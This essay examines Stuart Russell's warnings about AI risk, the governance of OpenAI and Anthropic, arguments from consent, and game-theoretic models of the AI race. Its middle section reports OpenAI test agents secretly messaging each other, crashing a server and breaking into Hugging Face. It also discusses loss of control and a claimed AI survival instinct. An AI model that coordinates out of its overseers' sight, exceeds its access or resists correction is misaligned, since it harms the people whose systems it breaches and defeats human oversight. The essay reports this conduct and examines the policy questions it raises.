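# Stuart Russell's warning that a few people are deciding the future of AI

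## What Russell said, and the argument behind it

Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that the heads of a few companies are gambling with everyone's future by hurrying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Some of these leaders have themselves said that it might wipe out the human race, and Russell thinks governments are letting them continue. He made this case for two hours in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, and repeated its main points to journalists in New Delhi in February 2026.

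Russell started a doctorate at Stanford in 1982 and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. Other researchers know him mainly as the co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It came out in 1995, and in 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley to work on AI that can be proven to benefit people, according to Bove (2026), *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, in Fortune. *Human Compatible*, his book for general readers, followed in 2019, and in 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell* (2021). He is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which by his account has several thousand members, so he speaks as a campaigner as well as a scholar. He dates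 his turn to safety to a sabbatical in Paris around 2013, when he realized that success in building superhuman machines might be a catastrophe, but Air Mail dates his first warnings to the 1990s.

### The podcast and its titles

Steven Bartlett, an entrepreneur who used to work in social-media marketing, hosts The Diary Of A CEO, a podcast of long interviews. He told Russell on air that he invests in companies that speed AI up and also gives a lot of time to people who warn against it. By his count, about 20 million people downloaded or streamed his episode with Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI researcher.

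The Russell episode went out on 4 December 2025 under two titles, one about "6 people" deciding humanity's future and the other about 2030 as a possible point of no return. Russell makes neither claim, and nobody in the conversation says "six people". Bartlett comes closest when he asks who would collect the money if "five, six, seven, 10 massive AI companies" automated everyone's job. Russell talks about "the CEOs" and "a few companies" without counting them. The ones he names as aware of the danger are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

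The year 2030 comes from Bartlett too. He read out a list of executives' forecasts for human-level AI, most of them within about five years, and Russell answered, "I actually think it'll take longer." Two more phrases that are easy to mistake for Russell's, about why governments "won't regulate" and how AI could "replace humans by 2030", come from The Diary Of A CEO's show notes. The first is close to his view, since he accuses Washington of refusing to regulate, but the second conflicts with the only answer he gave on dates.

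The harshest lines are Russell's own. He said of the company heads, "They are playing Russian roulette with every human being", and described them walking into people's houses and putting a gun to their children's heads. He also estimated that human-level AI would be worth $15 quadrillion. Russell introduced the gorilla comparison, saying that humans could wipe out gorillas in a couple of weeks and the gorillas could do nothing about it, because humans are so much cleverer. Judging by the flow of the conversation, Bartlett then concluded that "maybe we become the gorillas", and Russell replied "Exactly".

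Russell was one of more than 850 people who signed an open statement of October 2025. When his host, Bartlett, described it as a call to ban superintelligence, Russell replied, "Sort of," and explained that the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development could go ahead safely.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings on AI, ran in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026 (Keating, 2026, *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*). Russell spoke to the press twice that week, and the two occasions are easy to confuse because the Indian broadcaster NDTV published both sets of remarks.

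In an interview with the news agency AFP at the summit on Tuesday 17 February, Russell accused governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. NDTV published AFP's text as *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026), but a stray quotation mark makes it unclear where Russell's words end and AFP's begin. Courthouse News printed the same passage with the marks in place, and there Russell says that each chief executive "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally". AFP paraphrased the reason, which is that investors would fire them, and Bove's retelling for Fortune added that competitors would take their place. AFP's paraphrase is fair, since Russell had said much the same on the podcast.

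The next day, according to live coverage by NDTV (2026), he appeared at the broadcaster's own conference in the ITC Maurya hotel. In its round-up of the speakers, NDTV (2026) gives the title of his session as "Who Decides? The Question at the Heart of AI". This time he focused on what company heads admit in private, and on a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that people should expect machines to take control. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he also pointed to a website where AI systems talk to one another and had begun inventing religions and proposing a private language. He offered this as a sign that humanity is losing control. This is thin evidence, because gods and secret codes are common subjects in human writing, and systems trained to imitate that writing will produce talk of them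 too.

Russell returned to New Delhi in November for another newspaper's conference, where he said that AI was picking up a survival instinct from the people it learns from, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). Those remarks are unrelated to the February ones.

### AGI, superintelligence and language models

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can understand and act in the world at least as well as a person across nearly all tasks. On the podcast, Bartlett defined AGI in terms of understanding, and Russell added the ability to act. Russell thinks an AGI should be able to operate a robot but could do a great deal of harm without one. Most influential people exert their influence through language, and a machine could write directly to three quarters of the world's population, in their own languages,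 around the clock.

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. In the podcast, the speakers switch between superintelligence and AGI without clearly marking the change. Gorillas are at our mercy because we are enormously more capable than they are, so the comparison applies more to superintelligence than to a machine that only equals us. To get from AGI to superintelligence, Russell relies on the "intelligence explosion", an idea the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. In Good's account, a machine good enough at AI research improves itself, becomes better at the research, and soon leaves people far behind. Someone could accept that AGI is coming and still doubt that superintelligence would quickly follow.

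The companies have been enlarging large language models, programs that write by predicting what comes next in a text. Training starts with a network of perhaps a trillion adjustable numbers, called parameters, set at random. The network is given a stretch of human writing and predicts the next word. An algorithm then nudges each parameter in the direction that makes the right word slightly more likely, and the process repeats over an immense quantity of text. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

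Russell asks listeners to imagine a chain-link fence covering a thousand square miles, in the dark, with somebody adjusting the links until the right signal comes out at the far end. He calls the adjustments random, which is imprecise because the algorithm calculates a direction for each one. But he is right that engineers design the network and the training procedure, and that nobody decides what any particular link is for or writes down the finished system's objective, meaning the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about.

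### The argument in eight premises

On the programme, Russell repeated most of his argument several times in different words and did not set it out in steps. Here is the argument in order.

1. Companies are trying to build AGI and may succeed soon. The "soon" belongs mostly to the executives. Russell himself calls AGI "virtually certain" in the coming decades unless a nuclear war intervenes or people hold back. He thinks the companies already have far more computing power than they need and lack an understanding of how to build it properly.

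2. People would not stay in control by default. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Russell expects it because a more capable machine with the wrong objective would win any contest with us, and because no one knows how to write down the right objective. King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, is his example of a wish that its maker specified perfectly and got wrong.

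3. The builders' own estimates of extinction risk, the probability that AI kills everyone, are intolerable. Russell cites 25% for Amodei and 30% for Musk. He would accept something like one in 100 million per year.

4. Few people make the choice, and they make it for everybody. "Did they ask us? No."

5. They cannot stop alone. Each company hurries because it expects its rivals to hurry, which is what makes this a race, and Russell says investors would replace any chief executive who pulled out.

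6. Governments could stop them but do not. One chief executive, whom Russell does not name, told him that it would take an accident on the scale of Chernobyl to change that.

7. Even safe AGI would leave most people without work. Russell says he has asked hundreds of researchers, economists and science fiction writers to describe a world in which machines do all the work and which people would want for their children. None has managed it.

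8. A safer design is possible: a machine whose only purpose is to further human interests, and which starts out unsure what those interests are. Russell studies it through a mathematical model called an assistance game.

### What rests on what

These premises support several different conclusions, and a critic who knocks out one of them may leave most of Russell's case standing.

The conclusion that the race is too dangerous to continue in its current form rests on the prospect of AGI, the loss of control and the estimates of risk. It depends least on when AGI arrives. If AGI is thirty years away, there is more time to prepare, but a machine that nobody can control is no safer for arriving later. Russell expects AGI later than the executives do, and he is still alarmed.

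Russell's argument also doesn't depend on the estimates being accurate. He calls the 25% figure a "seat of the pants guess" by people who do not understand their own systems, and he uses it as an admission rather than a measurement. Even if it were a thousand times too high, the risk would be one in 4,000, which is still far above what he would accept. If the figure were discarded entirely, he could still demand that the builders produce a better one.

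If the control premise is wrong and capable machines stay correctable by default, the extinction estimates lose most of their basis. The remaining danger is that people will misuse AI, for instance to engineer a pandemic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said at the NDTV event where Russell also spoke that the company puts safety mechanisms into its models before releasing them. Russell said on the podcast that the companies' safety divisions have no real power to block a release. This part of the case depends on whether the mechanisms would hold against a machine much cleverer than the people who designed them, and neither remark settles that.

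Russell's complaint that the public has not agreed to the risk holds whether six people are choosing or sixty. It would hold even if extinction were very unlikely, because by Russell's account the same people are also deciding to make most human work unnecessary. The spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, complicates the complaint. In November 2026 Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year such models could pose a threat comparable to arming billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). That danger comes from too many people having the models, and rules for a few companies would not reach a model already in circulation. Russell suggested that manufacturers build a lock into the chips.

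Russell's demand that governments step in depends on what companies and governments can each do. If a company could stop on its own, its chief executive would be more to blame, and the need for a law would be less obvious. If governments could not stop the race, his diagnosis would still hold, but his remedy would fail. Russell clearly believes governments can stop it. On the podcast, he wanted developers to prove that their systems fall below a fixed level of risk. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reported that by October 2026 he was criticising a proposal from Anthropic's leadership to slow development. He called instead for compulsory state certification before a model reaches the market, like the certification aircraft makers must obtain for an airliner. This preference makes sense on his premises, since a slower race can still end in a machine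 that nobody controls.

Russell's worry about work is independent of the risk of extinction. Jay Puri, an executive at the chipmaker NVIDIA, told the NDTV audience that he expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys. Russell sets two conditions for building AGI, a guarantee of safety and a plan for how people would flourish alongside it. If Puri is right, only the first still applies.

If Russell is right about the safer design, a strict rule pushes companies towards a different kind of machine. Otherwise, it amounts to a permanent ban on AGI. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell argued that a machine is easier to control if it is uncertain about the true objective. In October 2026, he said that perfect alignment, a complete match between a machine's goals and human ones, is unattainable. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because his design assumes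 that the match will never be complete.

Bartlett tested this hope by asking whether Russell would press a button that stopped all progress in AI forever. The montage at the start of the episode includes only the answer "Not yet". In the full conversation, Russell said he would gladly stop it for 50 years but hesitated over stopping it forever. When Bartlett insisted there would be no second chance, Russell said, "I think I'd probably press it." Asked why, he talked about how hard it would be to get the United States to regulate, and did not mention any doubt about the safer design.

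## Who the few people are and what they decide

When Russell says that a few people are choosing for everybody, "choosing" could mean deciding whether a company builds and releases a system, influencing that decision by funding the work, doing it or arguing against it, or blocking a system that others have decided to build. His claim is much more plausible as a narrow one, that a handful of people at each frontier company (one of the few that train the most capable models) can decide to build and release a system without the agreement of anyone outside the company. The broader claim that nobody else matters is plainly false, because investors, engineers and ministers all influence AI.

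Those people decide what to train, how fast to go, how much evidence of safety is enough and when to release. OpenAI faced such decisions in the summer of 2026, and outsiders know more than usual about them because things went wrong. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, has reconstructed the events. In May a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were leaving one another messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

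The break-in happened during testing, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied. The staff handling the problem advised against stopping, so Altman does not personally make every dangerous choice. But the people at the top control how much testing goes on and how easily an engineer can halt it.

OpenAI also wrote its own standard for what counts as safe enough, the Preparedness Framework. By September, according to Not For Private Gain, the company had classed its next model, Astra, as having critical hacking abilities without first adding to the framework the safeguards such a model would need. It had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In May, to comply with European rules and a California law, SB 53, it had published a second, narrower set of commitments. The framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, but under the newer document it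 only "may" ask for their input. California can penalize the company for breaking the newer commitments, but the company decided what they would be.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. Since October 2025 that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft had no right to choose directors, even though it held roughly 27% of the shares when the restructuring closed and the Foundation held 26%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

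Nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by campaigners, identifies Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano as the only exceptions. It also lists more than $2 billion in personal stakes that Altman holds in companies doing business with OpenAI.

Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Russell's remark that safety divisions cannot block a release was about the companies' own departments, whereas Kolter's committee belongs to the Foundation, which can dismiss the company's board.

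The veto's practical value is harder to judge. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed or why, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have any staff of their own. It is also unclear whether anyone told them about the escaping agents before July. Using formal power can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the employees threatened to leave.

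### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic published the terms on which it would sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that there are five classes of share and that the public can buy only Class A. Class A shares carry one vote each, but together they can never have more than 49.9% of the votes. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1% on almost everything that shareholders decide. Seven co-founders hold it through a company of their own. The share gives them no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

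If no majority of the seven agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes split the way the public's votes do. This implies that four people who vote together can decide any question the share covers. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, but Lichtenberg notes that they would keep this power even after giving away 98%. The share lapses only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

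The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through a single Class T share, and the founders' votes decide only the remaining seats. The trust exists to pursue a purpose rather than to enrich beneficiaries. Its power grew by design. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for the trust to choose one of five directors at first and eventually three.

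Four of the trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

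The trustees choose most of Anthropic's board, which can dismiss the managers who decide what the company trains, so the trustees would have to exercise their veto by changing the management. The board has a safety and risk committee made up of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Donald Trump's White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Because the trust controls the board, the stock exchange's rules excuse Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee.

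Even a founder can be left out of this small group. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing excludes Mann from the voting group, although Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a co-founder.

Arrangements like these have a short and discouraging history. According to a Fortune (2026) article on a Harvard Law School paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, only three for-profit companies had ever appointed guardians of a mission with power to override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, is now in open conflict with its parent company. Three cases are too few to support much of a prediction.

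### Meta, xAI, Google and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each control a majority of the shareholder votes in their companies. Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Benzinga. Musk's AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, where he controls more than 80% of the votes but is entitled to about 42% of the cash flow, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

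Google also had two classes of share when it went public in 2004, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept the class with ten votes per share. Demis Hassabis, one of the executives Russell names, runs a subsidiary there, and his superiors could overrule him on any of these decisions. Microsoft, by contrast, has one vote per share and no dominant owner, so its directors answer mostly to large investment funds.

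OpenAI's eleven Foundation directors, Anthropic's seven founders and four trustees, Zuckerberg, Musk and Google's two founders total 26 people. Microsoft's directors would bring the total to a few dozen. "Six people" is about right for the executives who decide from week to week, but it undercounts those with formal power.

These arrangements weaken Russell's claim that investors would replace any chief executive who pulled out of the race. At Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, outside shareholders lack the votes to do so. They could still sell their shares or refuse to provide more money, which is a serious threat to a company that needs a lot of it, but a founder who cannot be outvoted has more room to stop than one who can. The few people with this control are therefore more responsible for what they choose.

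### What the insiders concede

Amodei has publicly accepted much of the complaint. In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He gave this as a reason for regulation.

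In February 2026, Dario Amodei told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness" to who ends up leading AI companies. Power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", he said, as quoted by Angelo (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*. Altman has made a similar point in a more hopeful tone. When OpenAI filed to go public in June, he argued that AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

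Amodei's admission that "no one" elected him matters because he thinks these decisions are too important for people in his position, and because he went on to make them. By itself it concedes little, since nobody elects the head of a car company either. Critics have a less flattering explanation. When Anthropic publicized a cyberattack carried out with its AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was scaring people so that regulators would crush open-weight competitors. Amodei answers that warning people about your own product is bad marketing. Whoever is right about the motive, the October filing confirms the fact he concedes. Eleven months after calling himself uncomfortable, Amodei was one of seven people holding a share that ordinary investors can never outvote.

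There is a decent defence of letting seven people who worry about AI keep the votes. If they gave them up, the votes would go to investors who may worry less. Spreading power among shareholders also would not give it to the public.

### Who else has a say

Investors have less formal power than you might expect from the size of their investments. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic stock that carries no votes except where the law requires them, and Microsoft cannot appoint OpenAI's directors. Investors can still influence companies by moving their money, which Russell said on the podcast that people do quickly if they think a company is falling behind.

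Governments have more power, and have occasionally used it. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow its restructuring, and they obtained 20 concessions. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and California was already investigating the Hugging Face break-in. But these inquiries began after the incidents had happened. Congress has passed no law that makes commercial developers test their systems for safety, so a federal official who was worried about a new model would have no routine way to stop it.

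A government can also be a customer, and a big customer can shape what a company builds, though it usually pushes for more capability. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed the contract.

A federal jury ruled against Musk's lawsuit on 18 May 2026, leaving control of OpenAI unchanged. But the trial forced people to testify, and without it the public would not have Kolter's evidence about the delayed models or the testimony of former directors that Altman had misled them.

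Leading researchers could challenge the chief executives, since nobody can build a frontier model without them. But when OpenAI's employees acted together in November 2023, they used their power to restore the chief executive. Individual researchers can leave, but their knowledge then usually goes to a competitor, which changes who is ahead without making any company stop.

The makers of open-weight models add to the number of people deciding, and some of them work in China, where several leading developers are based. This doesn't help the public much, because people have no say in these developers' plans either.

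### What happens to people who object

If employees are the main internal check on a company, it matters whether they can disagree and keep their jobs. The best-known early departure was Jan Leike, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI and quit in May 2024. According to TIME, Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman acknowledged the criticism and said there was a lot more to do. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left around the same time as Leike, who moved to Anthropic. On the podcast, Russell called them the company's "main safety people".

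According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved four safety-focused teams over roughly two years. It dissolved the last of them, which prepared for severe risks, shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has also had departures, including Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure, inside and outside the company, to set aside what matters most. That same month, Amodei admitted to being under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

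OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is more serious because they did not choose to leave. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called it a "breach of trust". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what information the three had mishandled.

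The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

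Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the three shared. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can have a genuine rule about confidential material and still enforce it more eagerly against people who cause trouble. The effect on everyone else depends less on the motive. An outside evaluator gets much of its information from employees, and an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs after such contacts has a reason to say less. The researchers told the oversight bodies that they feared this. If they are right, the dismissals weakened METR's influence as well as the researchers' own.

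### The argument from consent

Russell complains that the company heads are risking everyone's lives "without our permission". Spelled out, the argument has three premises.

1. The risk falls on everyone, including people who have never used AI or made a penny from it.
2. Nobody asked those people whether they would accept it.
3. It is wrong to impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to bear it.

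It follows that the companies are doing wrong even if no harm ever results, just as a man who fires a gun into a crowd and misses has still wronged the people in it.

The second premise is true. The first depends on there being a risk, and some researchers doubt that there is much of one. But the argument is aimed at particular people, and several of them have put the chance of extinction at about a quarter, so they can't reply that they see no danger. A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible may be mistaken, even recklessly so, but isn't knowingly risking anyone's life.

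The third premise is too strong. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk of death without asking them, and nobody thinks this makes all driving wrong. Russell doesn't hold the strong version either, since he would allow AI whose risk was low enough and doesn't ask for a vote of the whole human race. He needs only a weaker premise, that imposing a risk above some small level requires the agreement of the people who bear it, or of somebody entitled to agree for them. Whether agreement on their behalf is enough depends on what kind of imposition this is, and two comparisons support different answers.

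Suppose a company wants to build a dam above a town, and everyone in the town will drown if it bursts. Most societies require a permit and an inspection by independent engineers, and they make the company pay if something goes wrong, but they don't require every resident's consent. A resident who voted against the dam and lost has a grievance, but probably has not suffered the kind of wrong Russell is describing. Now suppose the company builds without a permit, while its own chief engineer says the dam has a one in four chance of failing. The company is doing wrong from the day it starts building, even if the dam turns out to hold.

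If a drug company secretly put an experimental medicine in the same town's water, a permit would not make this acceptable. The town council cannot enrol residents in a drug trial by majority vote, however promising the drug, because each person has a right to refuse. If AI is like this, the risk would require unanimous agreement, and no government could authorize it.

The dam is a better comparison than the drug trial because nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole species. In a drug trial, one person can refuse and the others can carry on. If each person had a right to refuse the risk from AI, any one of them could stop AI for everybody. That would be a serious loss if AI does what its makers hope. Amodei thinks it could help cure most cancers, and a patient who is dying now has a reason to want it soon that a healthy objector lacks.

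Still, AI differs from a dam in ways that should make the permit harder to get. A resident who distrusts the dam can move away, but nobody can move away from AI. A dam builder also has a reason to be careful, because they may have to pay compensation, whereas after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

### Whether governments have consented for us

If public authority can stand in for individual consent, the companies have an obvious reply. Elected governments know what the companies are doing and have let them continue, and voters can replace those governments. On this view, the public has consented through its representatives, as it does to most things, and Russell has merely failed to persuade them.

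Russell seems to accept that governments have the right to decide, since he told listeners of The Diary Of A CEO to contact their members of parliament or Congress. He objects that governments haven't decided properly. He accuses the companies of dangling "$50 billion checks" in front of them, meaning the investment the companies promise. He also says that supporters of faster development gave Trump money before the 2024 election in return for a promise not to regulate, though he introduced this claim with "as far as I can tell" and offered no documents to support it.

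The reply has a weakness even if no one is corrupt. An official who signs a dam permit has looked at the danger and made a decision, but no American authority has examined the risk of extinction from a frontier model and approved it. The closest thing is probably the agreement that California and Delaware reached with OpenAI, in which the two states approved a change in the company's legal form. A government can choose to do nothing, but inaction is poor evidence that anyone weighed the risk.

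Even a proper American permit would carry the consent of Americans only. Voters in India or Estonia did not elect Congress and cannot remove it, though a machine that escaped control in California would threaten them just as much. A treaty could fill this gap, but an American law could not, unless one thinks a country may expose foreigners to any risk it accepts for itself.

Opinion polls might show whether governments represent their voters on this issue. Russell told Bartlett that in "all the polls" most people, "80%, maybe", do not want superintelligent machines to exist. He named no poll, and within minutes Bartlett dropped the "maybe" and referred to "the 80% of the population". The wording of the question would matter a great deal, because someone can reject superintelligence outright or only until scientists agree that it is safe, which is the condition in the statement Russell signed.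 These two positions support different laws, but a yes-or-no poll would count them together. Without the wording, it is best to treat the 80% as Russell's impression of public opinion.

Russell's argument does not depend on how many people are in favour. Even a majority in favour would not give the companies permission to endanger the minority, just as a dam needs an inspection however popular it is. Public opinion matters more to the companies' side, because if a large majority were against, it would be hard to keep saying that governments had consented on the public's behalf.

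## Why the companies say they cannot stop

Russell says the heads of these companies cannot stop alone, even if they believe they are endangering everyone, including their own families. "Each of the CEOs of the main AI companies, I believe, wants to disarm," he told AFP in February 2026, but he said they cannot do so "unilaterally". Some had said so publicly and others had told him privately, according to *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* (Forster, 2026).

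That evidence covers fewer people than "each" suggests. On The Diary Of A CEO, Russell said he had not spoken to Altman about it. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* reports that he also told The Times he had not talked to Musk for years. So for two of the four chief executives he names, Russell is relying on their public statements. The private conversation he describes most fully was with an unnamed chief executive, who told him the companies were in an arms race that no single company could leave and only a government could end.

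Russell expects that if a company stops, its rivals will overtake it and its investors will replace its head. Both pressures grow with the money at stake. On the podcast he compared the race with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He put the project's cost at $20 billion in 2025 dollars and the coming year's budget for AGI at $1 trillion, 50 times as much, but for The Times he put the project's cost at $26 billion.

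The trillion looks too high for 2026. Bove reported in February that analysts expected American capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion that year. By October, the plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft added up to as much as about $740 billion, based on the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That would cover the cost of between 23 and 37 Manhattan Projects in one year, depending on which figures are paired. Calling it a budget for AGI is also imprecise, since many of these data centres will serve ordinary customers. But a company that stops training still has to pay for its buildings and chips, so stopping is expensive even before a rival takes advantage.

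### The race as a game

Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must either pause or race. The scores are invented, and higher is better. If both pause, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily, take risks and end up level. If one races while the other pauses, the one that races gets 4 and the other gets 0.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
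| A races | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trusting B doesn't change this. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, A can expect 3*q* from pausing and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1 from racing. Racing is better by exactly 1, even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

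Now suppose a company racing alone has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone, including its own people. The prize of 4 is then worth only 2 on average.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| A races | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses, with 3 against 2, and still does better by racing if B races. This is an assurance game, in which each side is willing to pause if it is sure enough that the other will. If A thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 1, so A does better by pausing whenever *q* is above 50%. Strictly, the catastrophe should also reduce what the companies get when both race. But if that payoff falls from 1 to 0.5, racing still beats the 0 that a company gets for being left behind, so this is still an assurance game.

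The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to penalize racing, and any penalty above 1 is enough because it makes pausing the better choice whatever the other company does. A promise without a penalty would not hold, since each company would gain by breaking it. In the assurance game, neither company wants to break the agreement if the other keeps it, so they mainly need a way to check that the other is complying.

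Checking gets harder as the number of companies grows. If A has three rivals, each independently 80% likely to pause, the chance that all three will is only 51%. With a fourth rival, the chance falls to 41%, and A should race given the numbers above. One rival that thinks the danger is imaginary can also spoil the arrangement for everyone, because its payoffs are still those of the first game.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

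In these tables, a company can only race or pause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) instead lets each team choose how much safety to give up. Each of *n* teams has a random skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures how much the teams hate to lose to one another.

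When no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. Giving up a little safety hurts a team only if it wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. But it also raises the team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/*μ*, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. The formula gives the safety level at which the harm and the benefit are equal.

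When *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety. The race is more dangerous when there are more competitors, when they are more hostile to each other, and when cutting corners counts for more than skill.

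The paper's most surprising result is that information increases the danger. If all the teams' skill levels are public, the leading team can keep its lead only if its safety level is no higher than the lead divided by *e*. Above that level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. For two teams with *μ* and *e* at 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This matters for anyone who hopes openness will calm the race. A company that publishes its test scores shows its rivals how far they have to go, but not whether it has paused, which is what they need to know in the assurance game.

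The model leaves out binding agreements and governments, and its teams race only once. It also assumes that safety only slows a team down, although customers may prefer a safer product. It is more useful for showing the direction of the pressures than for estimating any real risk.

### The calls to slow down

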